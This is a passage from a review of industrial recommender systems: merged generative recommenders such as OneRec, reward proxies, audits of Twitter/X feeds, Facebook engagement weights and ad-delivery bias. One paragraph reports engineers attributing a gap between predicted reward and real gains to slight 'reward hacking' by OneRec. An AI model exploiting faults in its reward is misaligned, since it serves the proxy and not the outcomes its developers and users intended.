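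So the old retrieval stage had probably been leaving out videos that the ranker could use. Since the ranker stayed the same, this experiment comes closer than most live tests to measuring the retrieval part of the regret described earlier. The main alternative explanation is the extra computation, because four decoders need 2.23 times as much as one. Wang and colleagues found offline that a wider search, which also takes more computation, improved every recall measure. They didn't run a live test that gave the general decoder the same extra computation.

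The test also shows why judging each source of candidates by one metric can mislead. People watched videos from the share decoder for about half as long as those from the general decoder, and videos from the new-content decoder for even less time. A team that ranked the decoders by watch time would have removed those two, even though total usage rose after engineers added the three specialized decoders. The watch-time decoder may have produced most of that rise, and only separate live tests of each decoder could show whether it did.

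### One model instead of a cascade

The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a Kuaishou system that goes further and merges retrieval and ranking. The report criticizes Kuaishou's cascade because hundreds of goals from users, creators and the company entered at different stages and conflicted, and because more than half of the computing resources for serving recommendations went to communication and storage.

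OneRec first learns to predict the videos that people saw in the past. The old recommender chose those videos, so a model that only imitated them couldn't do much better than the old system. The engineers therefore add reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries different outputs and receives a score, or reward, for each. For a sample of users, OneRec generates a group of candidate videos, and a separate reward model scores them. Training then uses each video's advantage:

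advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If four videos have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. Unlike in a cascade, the model that finds a video also learns from that video's reward, so engineers can train it directly on the final objective.

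The engineers tested OneRec for a week on 5% of traffic. One version showed the videos the model generated, and the other used the reward model to choose among them. The table gives the changes relative to the old cascade on the main Kuaishou app.

| Outcome | OneRec alone | OneRec with selection by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% |
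| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% |

On Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, time in the app rose by 0.06% without selection and 1.24% with it.

The results in the middle column give little support to the theory that conflict between stages was holding the platform back. OneRec alone had no separate stages, but it only roughly matched the cascade on time spent and did worse on likes, follows and comments. Perhaps the conflict had done little harm, or perhaps the new model had other weaknesses that offset the gain from removing it. Results clearly improved only when the engineers added a second model to choose among the first model's candidates, as a ranker does.

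OneRec matched the cascade at 10.6% of the operating cost, and a company could reasonably replace its cascade for those savings alone. Kuaishou expanded OneRec to about a quarter of its traffic.

### Other replacements, and the rankers inside them

At the online shop Shopee, *UniRec* replaced a cascade with a single generative model. (This is not the alignment method of the same name tested on RecFlow.) Orders rose by 4.76%, sales value by 5.60% and the click-through rate by 5.37%. A request took 110 milliseconds instead of 266.

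UniRec's training favors sales in two ways. It gives more weight to past interactions with items of high sales value. It also compares items the same person saw in the same request, making purchased items more likely relative to clicked ones, and clicked items more likely relative to ignored ones. A job site could rank hires above all other outcomes in the same way, although it would have very few hires to learn from.

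*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) replaced more than 15 retrieval models, a middle stage and a ranker at Yandex Music, a streaming service. The number of people who listened for at least seven minutes a day rose by 1.41%, and total listening time by 1.62%. The share of tracks that people left unfinished fell by 9.65%.

Gryphon-v2 is one model, but it includes a ranking module that reorders the generator's candidates. The module was trained to imitate a much larger "teacher" ranker that needed too much compute to run for every user. Only about 4% of the model's top ten tracks matched the teacher's choices from the same candidates without the module, compared with 57% with it. Generating good candidates and ordering them still seem to be different tasks, even when one model does both.

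The offline ranking metric would not have predicted this success. It measures the share of track pairs from past recommendations that a model puts in the right order, weighted by how much the listener's responses to the two tracks differed. A version of Gryphon-v2 trained on two weeks of data scored 58.9%, while the production ranker, trained on a year of data, scored 61.4%. The live version of Gryphon-v2 had more data than the offline one. The metric, like other tests on logged data, also covers only tracks that the old cascade showed.

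Other companies keep more of the old structure. In *OneLoc* (2025), Kuaishou's recommender for local services, a reward system scores the generated candidates by predicted sales value and passes on the top few. Tencent's system in *TGR* (2026) adds a generative retrieval model to an ordinary cascade, which raised the click-through rate by 0.60% and reading time by 1.70% in a two-week test. Alibaba's image search, described in the *PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (2026), mixes products from the new model with products from the old pipeline wherever that pipeline is mature. These hybrids suggest that a platform can combine a cascade with a single model.

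### How much of the gain comes from aligned objectives

Comparing a new model with an old pipeline measures the combined effect of everything that changed. OneRec uses about ten times as much computation per recommendation model as its predecessor. Gryphon-v2's teacher had beaten the production ranker in an earlier live test, so some of the gain might have appeared if Yandex had found a computationally efficient way to distill that teacher into the old cascade. Gryphon-v2 also received updates every ten minutes. Lipkina and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the contributions of the ranking module, its training and the frequent updates.

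UniRec generates a product's category before its code, which raised the share of target items in the top 50 from 45.8% to 53.7% in offline tests. The versions with and without this change were both single generative models, so the improvement did not come from merging stages.

A three-way test on the wholesale site 1688 separates some of these effects. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) compared a traditional recommender, an existing generative one, and the same generative one after further training. Over 15 days, the further-trained version brought in 25.3% more sales value than the traditional recommender but only 3.4% more than the existing generative one. The switch to a generative system therefore accounted for a gain of about 21%, and the further training for the rest. That switch changed both the architecture and the training, so the 21% doesn't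 measure better coordination either.

The OneRec paper provides the best estimate of how much aligning objectives helps, because it compares the model with and without reinforcement learning on the combined reward. This training raised time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, and watch time by 0.21% and 0.71%, respectively. These gains are much smaller than the largest ones reported for single models. On Kuaishou Lite, the gain in app time is less than a fifth of OneRec's total improvement in that metric.

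The successor described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) increased time spent in the two apps by another 0.47% and 0.74%. It learns from users' actual responses as well as from a reward model, and it adjusts watch time for the length of the video. Its new architecture needs 94% less computation for a model of a given size, so this comparison again combines the effects of a better objective and a better model.

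All these figures come from companies describing systems they decided to launch, and several of the systems are from Kuaishou. A company that tried to merge its stages and failed would have less reason to publish, so the average effect of such projects is probably smaller than the published one.

### The reward is still a proxy

A model that merges retrieval and ranking still needs a measure of what makes a recommendation good. When OneRec's reward was based only on predicted viewing, time in the app rose by up to 1.8% compared with the old system, but people viewed about 13% to 15% fewer videos in most of the tests. Fewer, longer views may not be worse, but the *OneRec Technical Report* cautions that longer viewing times don't necessarily mean better recommendations.

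In one of these tests, a change to the training method raised the predicted reward by 5.6%, but the gain in app time over the old system rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The engineers attributed this to slight "reward hacking", in which a model learns to exploit faults in its reward. This is an example of Goodhart's law within a single model, since there was no second stage that could have caused the discrepancy.

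Without filtering, OneRec also showed people more clips from "viral content farms", which mostly repost other people's videos. The engineers reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share exceeded a chosen limit. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, while watch time and app time stayed stable. Making this correction in one place was easier than making it in several stages, but someone first had to notice that the reward didn't account for content farms.

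The combined reward that OneRec finally used looks at first like an escape from fixed serving weights. A neural network produces a personalised score for each video, and it trains on clicks, likes, watch time and other outcomes together. But the training loss gives each outcome a weight, wₖ, that is the same for everyone. If qₖ is the true probability of outcome k for a given person and video, the score that minimises the printed loss is

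(w₁q₁ + … + w_K q_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

This is the ordinary serving rule, divided by a constant. The network may predict each person's behaviour better than the old system did, but the loss doesn't reflect that an application can be worth more to one person than to another. A perfectly trained single model using the serving weights from the earlier example would still show job A to the minority who prefer job B.

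The other systems have similar limits. UniRec is designed to increase sales value, which depends on price as well as on whether a purchase was a good one. Two sales metrics can also differ widely for the same change. In the image search test, transactions rose by 27.0% but sales value by only 8.9%, so the average transaction was worth about 14% less. Shoppers may have found cheaper products that suited them just as well, or the new system may just have been better at producing small purchases.

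The published results for OneRec, *Multi-Decoder OneRec*, *UniRec* and *Gryphon-v2* are not broken down by age, sex or any other user group. A 1.4% rise in active users could therefore hide a loss for some group, and nobody can yet say whether merging stages makes a recommender fairer.

There is slightly more evidence on the item side. In the test on 1688, the further training increased exposure and clicks for rarely shown products, but the comparison was only with the existing generative system. UniRec's engineers changed how they assign codes, which cut the share of all exposure going to the busiest 1% of codes from 57% to 26%. That figure can fall without any change for sellers, because popular products can be spread over more codes while each product gets as much exposure as before. Lipkina and colleagues did not measure artist diversity or the concentration of exposure, so the listening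 gains at Yandex could have come with a narrower range of artists.

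## Audits, surveys and company records

Most of the live results so far come from companies that judged their own systems by their own metrics. Outside researchers have instead copied people's feeds and asked them about each post, or changed the feeds and surveyed people afterwards. Leaked and published documents show how much weight a platform gave to each kind of user response, which neither of these methods can reveal.

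### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users through an online platform for paid tasks. Participants had to live in the United States, use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts.

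Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their engagement-ranked feed, covering the page while copying. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

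The table gives the engagement feed's average minus the chronological feed's, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
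| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings were normally distributed, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time, and more hostile about 57% of the time. Both differences are moderate. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed, so for political tweets, time spent favored the engagement feed while stated preference favored the chronological one. For tweets as a whole, people slightly preferred the engagement feed.

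Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed.

But nearly all of this feed's reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the feeds. A platform that gave people the political posts they asked for might therefore show them fewer opposing views. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without reducing readers' exposure to opposing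 views.

The analysis of the third feed was exploratory, and the feed was drawn from only twenty tweets, half of them already selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Stated preferences can also differ from utility, because people may give the answer they think they ought to give. The audit didn't test whether impulsiveness caused the gap, though the gap resembles the one in models of users with an impulsive and a reflective side.

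*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) combined surveys with a task in which young American adults designed feeds. It also found that ranking by stated preference could improve satisfaction. Participants thought that engagement metrics persist because they suit the platforms' business.

### Where later studies agree and clash

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets. On Facebook, however, switching users to a chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% in a 2020 experiment, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). That paper summarises a workshop with experts from seven large platforms, along with published and leaked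 evidence. Facebook's usual ranking included quality filters as well as engagement predictions, so the two feeds differed in more than their use of predicted engagement.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, avoided one weakness of the earlier audit by looking only at posts from followed accounts and examining which of them the ranking promoted. The engagement feed can also include posts from accounts a person doesn't follow, so it differs from a chronological feed in its sources as well as its order. They collected feeds from 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as caring or tradition.

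People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. This result is less favorable than that of the Twitter audit, where users slightly preferred the engagement feed overall. Both results can be true, because someone can value caring above tradition and still want to see a good post about tradition.

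Neither audit could show whether the feed changed anyone's opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Their hostility towards the other party and their well-being didn't change.

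Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after it is switched off. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of the people moved to the algorithmic one followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of the rest. A chronological feed therefore partly reflects past recommendations, and audits that use it as a baseline may underestimate the algorithm's effect.

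Two experiments that changed particular kinds of post seem to conflict with the finding on hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to push down posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After a week, participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. The extension removed about 91% of people's exposure to one kind of post, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out.

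Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, which suggests that any harm to the platform is small but doesn't rule it out. The like rate was 4.15% with the extension and 4.96% without it, and the reshare rate was 0.46% with it and 0.74% without. With 727 participants in that part of the study, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but they could also be real losses that a platform would care about.

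A larger experiment found that the effect on use depends on the platform. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months with 9,386 people. The rankings promoted posts that were constructive, appealed to both parties or came from reliable news sources. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. So X's own ranking apparently did not maximize the time people spent there, at least on desktop computers, the only devices the study's browser extension covered.

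People also reported slightly worse experiences with the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from two rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The ranking that added news also produced one of the largest falls in polarisation, so a platform would have to decide which outcome mattered more.

### What the weights reveal

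Platforms make such decisions when they set their serving weights. In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, a like got one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text got five, and a substantial comment or message got 30. Facebook then adjusted these points based on how close the people involved were.

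The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had counted an angry reaction as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in early 2020, before setting the weight to zero that September. If the scoring models predict 100 likes for one post and 40 angry reactions for another, the second post scores higher under the 2018 weight (160 points to 100) but lower under the early 2020 weight (60 to 100). The ranking changes because the company changed its judgement of how much an angry reaction should count, even though the models' predictions stayed the same.

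Facebook's researchers had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. According to the Post, after Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, users saw less misinformation and their activity didn't change. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook also stopped promoting political posts based on their predicted comments and shares.

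These documents show what the weights were and what some employees believed about them. Many critics also infer that the 2018 change made public debate angrier. This is plausible, because publishers had a reason to write posts that provoked comments, but it is hard to test. Facebook compared users with a group kept on the old ranking for six months and, in a survey of 100,000 people, found no difference in general well-being. But both groups read posts by the same publishers, so the comparison would have missed any harm caused by publishers changing what they wrote.

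*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes a 2012 post in which YouTube treated more watching as a sign of happier viewers. The post is good evidence of what YouTube believed about its proxy. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, has argued that the proxy rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who distrust other media watch more YouTube. The 2012 post can't settle his claim, which is about the proxy's consequences.

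Twitter's published weights don't by themselves show how much each kind of engagement contributes to a tweet's score. In the ranking code it released in 2023, a predicted reply had 27 times the weight of a predicted like (13.5 versus 0.5). But replies are much rarer than likes, and Twitter explained in its notes on the code that it had originally chosen the weights so that each kind of engagement contributed about equally to the average score. For example, if a typical tweet has a 2.7% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, each adds 0.0135 to the score.

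The weight on replies matters most for tweets unusually likely to provoke them. If an insult raises the chance of a reply from 0.1% to 0.5%, the tweet's score rises by 0.054. The chance of a like would have to rise by almost 11 percentage points to add as much.

Epstein and colleagues suspect this helps to explain their results. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to content that conflicted with their values. If the ranking treats those replies as a sign of interest, it will show Democrats more posts they disagree with. The evidence for this loop is thin, though. The analysis covered 149 people and 961 engagements, about 65 (6.8%) of which were replies. The feeds also date from more than a year after Twitter published the weights. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

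Even the companies have no standard way to find the weights that keep the most users in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues explain that experiments can cover only a few of the possible combinations of weights, while ordinary usage data have the problem with correlations between users described earlier. Engagement predictions do help, since people moved to a chronological feed in the 2020 experiments spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months.

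The best evidence of a proxy gain reversing in a deployed system comes from leaked Facebook records, which Cunningham and colleagues also summarise. Facebook removed several quality terms, including penalties for clickbait, from some users' rankings. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. A two-week A/B test would have favoured the wrong decision in both cases.

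### Asking users, and predicting what they would have said

Companies know that clicks can mislead, and many now survey users directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in their rankings. Very few people answer a survey about any given post, so a platform trains a model to predict what each person would have said. It then uses this prediction, which is another proxy, in the ranking score.

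One platform reported that such predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. If both are normally distributed, the post with the highest prediction out of 1,000 would get a real answer only about 0.65 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3.2 for the best post. The third feed in the Twitter audit used people's real answers, so a platform that relied on predictions would probably achieve much less.

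Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more recent system. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, and converts each rating to a yes or no. A small model learns to predict this yes or no, mostly from the main ranker's existing predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviour. The final ranking formula includes the small model's prediction.

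The new model was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the old rule for guessing people's interests. Of the videos it labelled as matches, 63.2% were, up from 48.3%. These figures, combined with the share of true matches that each method found, imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches. A model that labelled every video a non-match would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule but less often than the new model.

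In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention. These are the company's own figures, and the ratings come from the same kind of survey that the model was trained to predict. Facebook also uses the survey model's output to train part of its retrieval stage. That part is therefore trained on predicted survey answers, and even people's actual answers are only an indication of what they valued.

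The choice of survey question matters too. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, 2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Their answers predicted next-day return better than engagement or two other survey questions did, and a ranking that used them improved retention in a 14-day A/B test. But this question is designed to predict the company's north star metric, and a person can expect to return to something they would rather give up. The answers had a correlation of 0.63 with whether people thought a video had been worth their time, so the two questions overlap but are not interchangeable.

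People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. If half of a video's viewers are happy with it, and 4% of the happy viewers answer but only 2% of the others do, two thirds of the answers will be positive. Bakhshi and colleagues give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond, based on their age, region, activity and time on the platform. This works only if people who answer are otherwise similar to people of the same kind who don't.

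Buttons such as "show me less of this" let users say more directly what they want, but on most platforms at most a few per cent of users press them. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook used such feedback to predict which posts people would dislike, the score for posts being "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%.

### Job and housing ads

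The most thorough outside evidence on differences between groups concerns advertising, because anyone can buy an ad and see who receives it. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, with settings that treated men and women alike. It reached over 20% more men than women. Women who saw the ad were more likely to click on it than men, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the difference. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute it to other advertisers paying more to reach women, especially younger ones, so that an ad that buys the cheapest views mostly reaches men. This resembles Dwork and Ilvento's theoretical case, in which a fair job advertiser competes with sellers of household goods.

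There are also causes other than prices. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook ads for different jobs with the same budget and target audience. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female.

People's qualifications might justify some differences of this kind. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore compared ads for jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women, such as delivering pizzas for Domino's and groceries for Instacart. Facebook still delivered the ads differently by gender, in line with the existing workforces. They found no significant difference on LinkedIn.

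In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to change its ad delivery. Its Variance Reduction System, introduced for housing ads in January 2023 and later extended to jobs and credit, corrects the final output instead of any one model. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares them with everyone eligible to see it under the advertiser's settings. If a group is under-represented, the system changes how strongly the ad competes in later auctions to reach that group, then measures again. It uses group totals and estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

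The settlement required the difference between the two audiences to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race by the end of 2023. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They found that it reduces the differences, but advertisers pay more for each person reached, so the same budget reaches fewer people.

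Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's measure. It counts views of an ad rather than the people who see it, so 400 views by women could mean 400 women or 100 women who each saw the ad four times. It also lets Meta equalise access by levelling down. If an ad reaches 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, Meta could show it to 250 of each or to 200 of each. The second option would help no women and would take the ad away from 100 men. The researchers tested a simpler alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so Meta's method was apparently more expensive than it needed to be.

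### Finding the component responsible

An outside audit can show that a system treats groups differently, but it can seldom show which part of the system is responsible. Suppose a job site shows a suitable engineering vacancy to 20% of men and 12% of women. Retrieval may find the vacancy for 40% of men and 24% of women, and the ranker may then show it to half of those men and half of those women. Or retrieval may find it for 40% of both groups, and the ranker may show it to half of those men but only 30% of those women. An outside auditor would see the same result in both cases, but a retrieval team's work would help only in the first.

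The feed studies have the same limitation. Milli and colleagues couldn't tell whether angry tweets came from the choice of candidates, the engagement predictions or the weights. Published weights help only if the platform still uses them. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can change its algorithm in the middle of a study without telling anyone.

Auditors can sometimes narrow down the cause of a result by carefully designing the input. Ali and colleagues ran ads with images that were almost completely transparent, so people saw a blank picture while Facebook's software could still read the image. Facebook still showed ads with hidden pictures that stereotypically appeal to men to more men, much as it did when the pictures were visible. Since people couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, the difference must have come from Facebook's automatic analysis of the images. But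 the experiment couldn't identify which of Facebook's models used that analysis. For that, an auditor would need the company's records of what each stage received and passed on.
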